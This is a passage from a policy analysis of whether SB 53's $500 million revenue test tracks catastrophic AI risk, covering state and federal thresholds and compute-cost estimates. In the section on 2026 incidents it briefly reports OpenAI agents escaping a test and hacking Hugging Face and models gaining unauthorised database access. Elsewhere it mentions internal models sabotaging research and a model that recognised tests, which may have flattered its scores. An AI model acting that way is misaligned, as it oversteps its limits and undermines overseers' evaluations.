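Legislators' main reason for having a revenue test was to avoid overburdening small start-ups. The July analysis gave this reason for the $100 million threshold, and the floor analysis of the 2 September text repeats the sentence almost word for word, with $500 million in place of $100 million. Because the same reason was given for both figures, it doesn't explain why legislators raised the threshold.

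They also wanted the heavier duties to fall on companies that could afford them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its September analysis that the two tiers let the bill place stricter obligations on "better-resourced" developers while keeping a baseline for the rest. Wiener's office similarly described the companies in scope as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But a laboratory can spend that much without having any revenue.

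Two other reasons are plausible, but they are inferences. The first is that a revenue threshold lets the state concentrate its few staff on the companies that matter most. California's Department of Justice estimated that the bill would cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight new posts and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb the expense. It made that estimate when the Attorney General was still due to receive the incident reports. No legislative analysis connects these costs to the revenue test, and the saving would be modest because so few companies train models of this size.

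The other is that lawyers can check a revenue figure more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. The drafters showed a similar concern in the July text, which directed the Attorney General, who at that stage had the power to redefine "large developer", to prefer definitions that a company could apply before it started training, that were simple, and that outsiders could verify. Revenue meets the first two criteria well, but it meets the third poorly when the laboratory is private. However, those instructions concerned future revisions, and the committee did not say that it had chosen revenue because of them.

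The record contains only one explanation for the increase. The committee's September analysis lists it among thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of the analyses explains why the new figure was $500 million.

### Who wanted the change

No opponent requested the increase in the letters that the legislative analyses reprint, though one would expect such a request if the increase was a concession to opponents.

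The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote jointly after the 5 September amendments to oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. One of their headings reads "SB 53 should focus on model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies, such as DeepSeek, can build powerful and dangerous models, so by their reasoning a higher revenue threshold makes the bill worse.

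Their best evidence was a report by the governor's own working group, which calls general thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable". Such thresholds can miss small companies with influential models and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53's compute test largely prevents the second problem but not the first. In July the committee had relied on the same report to justify adding the revenue test, quoting its warning that training compute works best as a first filter. The report supports having a second test, but advises against one based on the developer's size.

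The three groups overstated how much the bill left out. They wrote that it covered models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but developers below that line had lighter duties. The groups also had an interest in the outcome, because their members include some of the largest technology companies, which would carry heavier duties than their smaller competitors. That interest may have influenced their argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

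Chamber of Progress, another industry association, objected in its letter to an "arbitrary" threshold of $100 million in compute costs and wanted a test based on a model's capabilities, uses and setting instead. SB 53 had no compute-cost threshold in July or September, so the association was probably thinking of SB 1047 or had misread the revenue test.

Anthropic supported the bill with the $500 million threshold, although its own proposal two months earlier had mentioned $100 million. In its letter to legislators, it praised the exemptions for smaller companies, saying that these companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. The bill's sponsors went further and wrote that SB 53 "would impose no burden on smaller companies". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reprinted that claim in its analysis of the final text. The claim is no longer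 accurate for that text, because every frontier developer has some duties whatever its revenue. The sponsors' letter also describes a power for the Attorney General to redefine which companies are covered. Legislators had already removed that power, so the sponsors evidently wrote the letter for an earlier draft.

Press coverage adds little about the origin of the $500 million figure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to technology industry lobbying. That is consistent with the committee's phrase about opposition concerns, but the attribution covers the law as a whole rather than the $500 million figure specifically. The request for that figure may have come in a private meeting, or Wiener may have offered it to win votes.

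The concession had little effect at first. When the act took effect in January 2026, OpenAI, xAI with its affiliates, Google and Anthropic all had revenues far above $500 million for the preceding year, so either threshold would have put them in the same tier. The increase helps a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and has revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and no well-known laboratory was in that position.

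### New York and Illinois

New York moved from a cost test to a revenue test within a few months of California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced the $100 million training-cost condition with definitions modelled closely on SB 53's. The amended act keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and applies its main duties to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

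Most developers can therefore use one calculation for both states. New York's law also has the same uncertainties as California's about what counts as revenue and which companies count as affiliates. A New York court could resolve them differently, since neither state's courts are bound by the other's reading of similar language.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, groups the three state laws together because all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their definitions may differ, however, so a developer below California's revenue threshold still has to check the Illinois statute separately.

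### The federal draft of September 2026

The $500 million figure has also entered the federal policy debate. In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Quartz (2026), the developer would also need either more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Anthropic had mentioned a $100 million figure a year earlier and now used California's instead, but counted only AI revenue. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales and $20 million in AI revenue would meet SB 53's revenue test but not the framework's.

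A draft federal bill followed, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The confidential 37-page discussion draft, last edited on 29 September 2026, has two tiers of developer, a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a $500 million revenue test. It has no sponsor or bill number, and some sections are still blank.

The document does not name Anthropic. Politico first connected the company to it, citing three unnamed people. According to press accounts relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson has since confirmed the draft and said that it represented the proposals in the June framework.

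| | Compute line | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100m |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | 10^26 | None |
| SB 53, as enacted | 10^26 | Revenue above $500m, affiliates included, for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500m for the main duties |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500m, or AI research and development above $1bn |
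| Federal discussion draft, September 2026 | 10^25 | Revenue test at $500m |

Moving the compute line down by a factor of ten brings in much smaller models. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

operations, which is just over the draft's line and about a tenth of California's. Cursor's Composer 2, at roughly 1.2 × 10^25 operations, is a real example. Cursor's own share falls just short of the draft's line, so its position could depend on whether Moonshot's share counts. Rijo reports that the draft adds later modifications to the original training run and treats anyone who has trained such a model as a frontier developer, which suggests that Cursor would be one.

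The draft would also preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Safety advocates mostly criticized that provision and the difficulty of getting a court to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the preemption wording.

The main objection to the developer test was that it would cover too many companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. The objection fits his broader accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported in August,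 that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow.

Sacks's argument is strong for the compute line. Chips get cheaper and training budgets grow, so a fixed line at 10^25 operations will catch more companies every year, many of them start-ups. His argument is weaker for the upper tier, because a start-up would also need $500 million in revenue to enter it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, made a similar point about a $500 million threshold when he told WIRED, "It’s hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's reporter doubted this, suggesting that a handful of promising start-ups could meet the thresholds now that a competitive model takes billions of dollars in capital.

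Anthropic's history supports the reporter's view. The company was less than four years old at the end of 2024, and its annual revenue passed $500 million in 2025.

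## Whether revenue tracks catastrophic risk

Anthropic had been selling some of the world's most capable models for more than a year when its annual revenue passed $500 million. If laboratories usually build such models before they reach that revenue, the revenue test imposes the heavier duties only after the danger already exists.

Supporters of the test rely on two claims. One is that companies with large revenues build and run the more dangerous models. The other is that such companies can better afford to write a plan, hire assessors and file reports. A company's wealth doesn't determine how dangerous it is, so evidence for one claim does little to support the other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, advises lawmakers to decide what a threshold is for before they choose it.

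SB 53's wording mostly supports the claim about ability to comply. Under its instructions for the yearly review of the definitions, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, "frontier developer" should cover companies "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" ones. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), likewise describes the act as aimed mainly at well-resourced companies at the frontier.

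A poor match between revenue and risk is a defect even if revenue is a good measure of a company's ability to comply, because the revenue test decides which companies must assess their models for catastrophic risk and publish a summary. When a company below the $500 million threshold has a dangerous model, the public does not get that summary, whatever the Legislature's reason for the exemption.

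### The argument that revenue measures risk

Nobody set out this argument in full while the bill was in progress. Anthropic's letter to legislators came closest, with its remark that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. A complete version has four premises:

1. A model needs frontier-scale training to be capable of catastrophic harm.
2. Only a very wealthy developer can pay for such training.
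3. Developers that wealthy have large revenues.
4. Revenue also reflects how widely people use a model, and so how many chances it has to do harm.

For some years, training compute was a fair guide to what a model could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. It outperformed every other frontier model in mathematics and coding, and a far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of them at coding. Such models also do better the longer they work on a question, but SB 53 doesn't count that extra compute because it is used after training.

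*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 137 and its o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 was one of the three models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and o3 was not. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, but if the list is right, the compute test covers GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

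Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models in March 2025, and one of them was Alibaba's QwQ-32B. As its name indicates, it has about 32 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model that size reaches 10^26 operations only after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14 tokens

or 520 trillion, about 35 times as much text as DeepSeek-V3 had. The state's own experts therefore counted as frontier a model that almost certainly falls far below SB 53's line.

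These results weaken the first premise, which holds only if dangerous abilities are out of reach below 10^26 operations. They don't prove that smaller models are dangerous, because a model can score well in mathematics without being able to help with a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models above the threshold are especially likely to be catastrophic. They write that the bill's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

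### The price of a 10^26 run

The usual way to price a training run is to work out how many hours of chip time it needs and multiply by the rent. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the models of 2023 to 2025, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another, so a developer might get 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each. At that rate:

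10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 an hour ≈ $140 million

A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips.

We can check the method against figures DeepSeek published for one of its training runs. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $4.6 million by the same arithmetic. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The estimate is roughly right, though about 18% below DeepSeek's figure.

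Newer chips change the price of reaching the threshold. The B200, which Nvidia began shipping in volume in 2025, is about 2.25 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers can also do much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on these chips. SB 53 counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same, so a developer that switches to 8-bit reaches the threshold at half the cost. The $4 rent for a B200 is an assumption, since prices vary with contract length and demand.

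| Chip and arithmetic | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $2 | $139m |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 31 million | $4 | $123m |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | 15 million | $4 | $62m |

At $6 an hour, the B200 figures rise to $185 million and $93 million. A commenter under backslashN's post puts the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic at 4.4 times, instead of two, on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. That would lower the price again.

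Each of these sums covers one successful run. A laboratory also pays for staff, data, failed runs and the many experiments it uses to decide what to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If a $140 million final run accounted for a tenth of a laboratory's research computing, that computing would cost $1.4 billion in total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a laboratory divides its compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow.

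The second premise therefore holds for a company that has to discover how to build a frontier model, but it is weaker for later entrants. Once the methods have spread through papers, departing staff or theft, a newcomer can skip most of the experiments and pay for little more than the training run.

Training a model to a given level of capability also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI describes how better software reduces the compute required. If software alone cut that requirement by a factor of three each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later and cost about $15 million at H100 prices. The new model would fall outside SB 53 despite having the same capabilities.

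### Laboratories with billions in funding and few sales

Even when a model does cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer doesn't need that much revenue to pay for it. Investors have put very large sums into laboratories with almost nothing to sell. The table shows three American examples and how many $140 million training runs each could have paid for if it had spent all its money on them.

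| Laboratory | Raised by the end of 2025 | Runs of 10^26 operations | On sale in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3bn | 21 | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines | About $2bn | 14 | A service for fine-tuning other developers' models, from October |
| Reflection AI | Over $2bn | 14 | A coding agent |

None of the three has published its 2025 revenue, but with products like these it is very unlikely that any of them came near $500 million. Any of them that trained a frontier model would be in the lower tier in 2026, unless a company with large sales controls it. In May, none appeared on Epoch AI's list of developers with models above 10^26 operations, so they may not be frontier developers yet. But all three can afford to train a frontier model whenever they like, so the third premise is false for them.

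Revenue also failed to track risk in Anthropic's case. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its strictest safeguards up to that time, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have put it in the lower tier. Anthropic published its assessment, but the act would not have required it to.

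These laboratories also weaken the claim that revenue measures ability to comply. Suppose writing and maintaining a framework, including the assessments behind it, costs $3 million a year. That is 7.5% of revenue for a laboratory with $40 million in sales, but only 0.15% of the money available if the laboratory has $2 billion from investors. It is also about 2% of the cost of a single $140 million training run, and a company that can afford such a run can nearly always afford to comply. Revenue is a better guide to ability among companies that fund their spending from sales, but young AI laboratories mostly spend investors' money.

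Unlike the American start-ups, Chinese developers of open-weight models have already released strong models. Zhipu had revenue of about $43 million in 2024 and MiniMax about $30 million, both less than a tenth of the $500 million threshold for the upper tier. Each then raised more than $500 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, enough for at least three training runs at the H100 price.

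So far, though, the compute test has done more than the revenue test to keep Chinese laboratories out. DeepSeek-V3 reached only a thirtieth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens, and the two stages together used about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model above the threshold, it would enter the upper tier immediately because of its shopping revenue. Moonshot would have only the lighter duties for a model of the same size unless its sales had passed $500 million.

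### Four routes to harm

Revenue might still be informative if it tracked a model's opportunities to do damage. Whether it does depends on how the damage occurs.

The fourth premise is strongest when a customer misuses a model that the developer sells. More customers mean more people who might try, but revenue is a poor guide to the number of customers. At $20 a month, $500 million a year is about 2.1 million subscribers. A developer that charges large companies $10 million each reaches the same revenue with 50 customers, and an app that gives its model away to 100 million people may earn nothing. If one user in ten million would try to make a weapon, the subscription business would have about 0.2 such users on average and the free app would have ten. Of the two, only the subscription business would have revenue near the upper tier's threshold.

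Revenue can be a misleading measure of risk when a model's weights are freely available. Other companies can host the model and collect the fees, so the developer's share of the income from it may shrink as the model spreads. Anyone with enough hardware can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see who does so or recall the copies. A developer that sells access can at least watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

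Thieves have more reason to steal the weights of a more capable model, but whether they succeed depends on the developer's security. Higher revenue probably reduces this risk, because a rich company can hire a large security team. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 400 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive. If two developers have equally capable models but only one exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, the one with less revenue may well be easier to rob. SB 53 requires only the one above the threshold to explain how it secures its unreleased weights.

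A developer can lose control of a model it uses internally even if it has no customers. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was one it used internally and had not released. It scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale. A model like that can attack a computer network, or sabotage the research it is helping with, before it has earned any revenue. Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that safe superintelligence would be its first product. If it keeps to that plan, it will have no revenue until it releases that product, and all the risk from its models until then will come from internal use.

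Revenue matters somewhat even here, because a richer laboratory can run more agents at once and give them more to do. But laboratories can also pay for agents with investors' money. A smaller base model isn't reassuring either. Kaplan's article, as relayed by 机器之心, compares four recent Claude models on misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and scores fell steadily with size to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising tests, which could have improved its behaviour in them.

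### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence for using revenue as a proxy for catastrophic risk is where things have gone wrong. Ziosi and her co-authors report in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) that frontier models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. The most prominent case occurred at OpenAI, one of the richest laboratories, whose agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in 2026. The company's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, 26 times the threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by August the company wanted California to make the law tougher.

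On this record, a regulator would have been right to look first at high-revenue developers. But the record is not evidence that low-revenue developers are safe, because there are almost none to compare. Every developer publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations has revenue far above $500 million. The absence of incidents with such models at small laboratories may only mean that those laboratories have no such models.

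Suppose a few small frontier laboratories do exist, unannounced, and account for 5% of the hours that agents run at frontier laboratories, while the large ones account for 95% and have had two serious incidents. If the small laboratories had incidents at the same hourly rate, they would have had about 0.1 on average and would have about a 90% chance of having had none, so a clean record would be the most likely result whether or not they were careful.

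Outsiders also hear less about small laboratories. The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI that could notice and talk about it. An agent that tampers with its own developer's systems leaves traces only inside the company. A laboratory with 40 employees has fewer people to spot those traces and fewer journalists asking questions.

Revenue is also a poor proxy for what caused the hack. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test because they were capable and the company ran them with enough freedom to get out. The number of people who paid for ChatGPT did not directly contribute. A laboratory with investors' money and no customers could have run the same test.

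### A rich company with one modest model

The revenue test can also be wrong in the other direction. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales might use 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose assistant for its engineers. Even if the assistant were two years behind the best models and used only inside the company, the carmaker would be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A start-up with $40 million in sales would have neither duty, even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations, about nine times as many.

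This error does much less harm than exempting a dangerous start-up. A framework for one weak model can be short, and $3 million a year would be 0.006% of the carmaker's revenue. The burden on the state may be larger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule that covers too many developers draws officials' attention away from the models that most need it, and California has few officials who could understand the summaries.

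The compute test makes this error rare. Revenue alone doesn't make a company subject to duties, and few retailers, banks or oil companies will spend $60 million or more to train a model worse than ones they can rent. A system trained only to steer cars from camera footage probably isn't a foundation model, however much compute went into it. The revenue test therefore only has to separate the dangerous from the less dangerous among companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, and so far that group has given it almost nothing to do.

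### Rich developers below the compute line

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which shows the limit of that arrangement. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and on the estimate above their final training runs cost less than $140 million each at H100 prices. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) points out that better training methods can leave quite powerful models outside SB 53's coverage.

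A developer needs only one model above the compute threshold to count as a frontier developer, but most of the heavier duties cover only the models above that threshold. The table applies these rules to three laboratories with $2 billion in revenue each.

| What the laboratory has trained | Its status | What the framework must cover |
|---|---|---|
| An older model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a stronger one with 8 × 10^25 | Large frontier developer | The older model |
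| The same two, but it has deleted the older one | Large frontier developer | No model it still has |
| Only the model with 8 × 10^25 operations | Not a frontier developer | No framework required |

Each of the first two laboratories can sell its strongest model without publishing a transparency report, and can leave that model out of its summaries of internal-use assessments. SB 53 does not require a developer to cover such models, though one that writes a single safety policy for everything it builds probably will. If its published framework includes them, it might then have to do what the framework says about them, because a large developer must follow its own framework.

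The third laboratory has no duties under the act, despite its $2 billion in revenue, and its safety staff lack the act's special whistleblower protections. No leading American laboratory is known to be in this position, but some may be in future. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. Established laboratories would keep their status under the act because they have trained larger models in the past, while a new competitor with equally good models would never acquire it.

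Anthropic hasn't said which of its models fall below the threshold, and it may count compute differently from the statute. 机器之心 and 自由時報 both describe the figure as the compute for a single training run. The figure includes reinforcement learning, but SB 53 also adds the compute from the original run when a developer builds on one of its own earlier models. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then makes two later releases by continuing its training with another 2 × 10^25 operations each time, for totals of 7, 9 and 11 × 10^25. Each run is below the threshold, but the third release is a frontier model because its total is above it.

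Outsiders can't do this calculation because laboratories keep the numbers secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing even a rough figure puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家. He also said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that the 10^25 threshold it now favours would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains more efficiently. That comparison is a guess, since he can't see competitors' data, but it doesn't obviously serve Anthropic's interests.

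Revenue is a weak measure of danger, but the weakness is hardly noticeable while every company the test applies to is rich. The revenue test would matter much more if the compute line were lower. At H100 prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which hundreds of companies could raise. Most of them would have revenues well below $500 million, so the revenue test would determine which of a large and varied group had to assess catastrophic risk.

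### How far the lighter duties answer the criticism

Defenders of the act can reply that it does not exempt start-ups below the revenue threshold. The National Law Review explains that every frontier developer has basic duties, and that only the most demanding obligations are limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

A safety engineer at a laboratory with no sales has the same protection against retaliation as one at Google, and she can go to the Attorney General before anyone is hurt. This is a good answer to the claim that the revenue test lets small developers do as they please. The protection works best where employees know about a danger and are willing to speak.

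The answer is weaker for dangers that nobody has looked for. A small developer has no duty to test whether its model can help with a biological weapon, so its staff may have nothing to report. The ban on misleading statements doesn't help if the company makes no statement. Incident reports mostly come after deaths, injuries or very large losses, when it is too late to withdraw a model whose weights have been published. If a model stays inside the company, the developer doesn't even have to publish a transparency report.

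The defence also rests partly on timing. A laboratory that succeeds commercially will pass $500 million in revenue and enter the upper tier the following January, so the gap closes for companies that sell what they build. It remains for a laboratory that relies on investors' money, gives its weights away or keeps its best model for its own research. The lighter duties, like the heavier ones, apply only above 10^26 operations, so neither set covers a rich laboratory whose best models all fall below that threshold.

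## Other tests of a developer, and who can change California's

A legislature that wanted to cover rich laboratories with small models could base its test on how much a developer spends on AI research instead of on the size of its models. This test would also cover laboratories that have no products to sell, because it counts research spending whether customers or investors pay for it.

### The case for regulating companies

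Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in July 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Only research aimed at general models with roughly human or better abilities counts, so a maker of face-recognition software would not be covered, however much it spends. They offer the wording as an illustration and say legislators could pick another sum or count only spending on compute.

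Because this rule counts planned spending, it avoids the delay in California's revenue test. A laboratory that budgets $1.2 billion for 2027 is covered from the start of that year, even if its first sale is years away.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute is hard to count. A model may learn from text that another model generated, and the operations that produced the text may or may not count. The same question arises for work lost when a run crashes and resumes from an earlier save. A developer might also use a frontier model to find a better design for a much smaller model, which raises the question of whether the larger model's compute counts. SB 53 doesn't settle any of these questions. Two states with the same wording could answer them differently, and a company that wants to stay under the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that give the lowest count.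 Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training records, at a high cost to both sides and with no gain in safety.

They also argue that many dangers don't come from a single model. A company may guard a powerful training method badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Danger may also come from running two models together, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. SB 53 addresses some of this by requiring a frontier AI framework to describe internal governance and the security of unreleased weights, but the framework doesn't have to cover the theft of training methods.

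Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their model because they think AI development is much more like banking than drug development. American regulators mostly supervise the bank rather than its individual products, because those products change all the time and a failure elsewhere in the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve each drug individually because a drug takes years to develop and stays the same once it leaves the factory.

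A law could also cover developers based on whether their models have dangerous capabilities. One objection is that developers would then have a reason not to look for these capabilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. Such capabilities are also most likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The Claude models of 2026 support their warning that thresholds at 10^26 operations miss capable models. But the same models count against their forecast that the most powerful models of the next few years would exceed any compute threshold legislators set.

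Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a large gap in this approach. If dangerous abilities spread, developers well behind the frontier could release models that help people make biological weapons, and a $1 billion test would not cover those developers. A second scheme for those companies might work if there were few of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay small for long. They also consider strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, but think these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, but write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the developers themselves.

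They reply that the leading companies would still need rules of their own in such a world. That is a good reason to have a company-based test, but not to have only that test.

### SB 53 as a hybrid

A statute can use a test based on models to decide which developers it covers, then impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law that covers any developer with one model trained with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million of compute, and then regulates all of the developer's risky activities. Another version would cover only developers with both a large model and a large annual budget. They think such designs are well worth considering and could be a sensible step towards a test based wholly on the company. These designs keep a compute threshold, however, so the problems of counting compute remain.

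SB 53 is a hybrid of this kind, but it leans towards models, because most of its heavier duties concern only frontier models.

Legislators could make California's test focus more on companies, without changing the compute or revenue threshold, by restoring the July 2025 rule that also applied to a covered developer's smaller foundation models. The law would still not cover a laboratory that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

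### Tests based on the cost of training

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, covered a developer that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. An ordinary frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million at average published cloud rates.

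The second condition added nothing for an ordinary frontier model, because anyone who had trained one had already spent the $100 million. It did matter for distilled models. The act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, so a company that only distilled would have had to train about twenty such models at the minimum cost before the act covered it.

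In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a different combination of tests for federal law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. That spending can be spread across many runs, including runs for models below 10^26 operations.

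The blueprint defines a frontier model to include a model "undergoing training intended to use" the required compute, so a model one tenth of the way through a large run plainly counts. SB 53 is less clear, and the company and the state could argue over whether such a model counts.

ARI would also have a regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as training methods improve. Eventually the regulator would replace the threshold with a definition based on what models can do, with technical help from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to capability tests applies to that definition. ARI wants government examiners to test covered developers' models, which would make it harder for those developers to avoid unwelcome findings. But examiners would not test the models of a company outside the rules, so it would still have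 a reason not to test for capabilities that would bring it under them.

ARI's spending condition counts only the previous year's spending. A developer that spent $280 million on training in 2026 and $60 million in 2027 would no longer be covered in 2028, even if it was still selling the model it trained in 2026. New York's total was cumulative, so a developer that had passed $100 million stayed covered.

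How much computation a training-cost test allows depends on the price of chips. At the H100 rate of about $139 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. At the rate for B200 chips with 8-bit arithmetic, about $62 million, it buys 1.6 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that SB 1047's cost condition responded to critics who expected the bill to cover a growing number of ordinary models as compute became cheaper. A cost condition prevents that, but it also exempts a developer that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

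### Designation by a regulator

A regulator can also decide case by case. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, though its provider can try to rebut this. The European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

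The act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. The Commission can also amend the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the member states can block.

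Designation is the hardest of these tests to evade, because it relies on judgement rather than a fixed threshold that a company could stay just under by arranging its accounts or training runs. It is also the slowest and needs the most expertise. For example, Congress let a council of American financial regulators designate large non-bank companies for stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled the designation in March 2016. An AI developer could release several generations of models in those 15 months.

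### Five developers under each test

The five hypothetical developers below show how the tests compare. Their run costs use the chip prices above. The carmaker and the rich laboratory use the cheaper, newer chips.

| Developer | Largest model | Compute cost of that run | All AI training compute last year | All AI research last year | Revenue last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without sales, not yet released a model | 2 × 10^26 | $278m | $500m | $1.2bn | None |
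| Carmaker with a small AI unit, model for internal use | 1.1 × 10^26 | $68m | $90m | $150m | $50bn |
| Open-weight developer | 1.2 × 10^26 | $167m | $200m | $300m | $40m |
| Publicly funded university consortium, weights published | 1.5 × 10^26 | $209m at market rates, but free to the consortium | The same | $30m in cash | $30m in grants |
| Rich laboratory with small models on sale | 8 × 10^25 | $49m | $600m | $3bn | $2bn |

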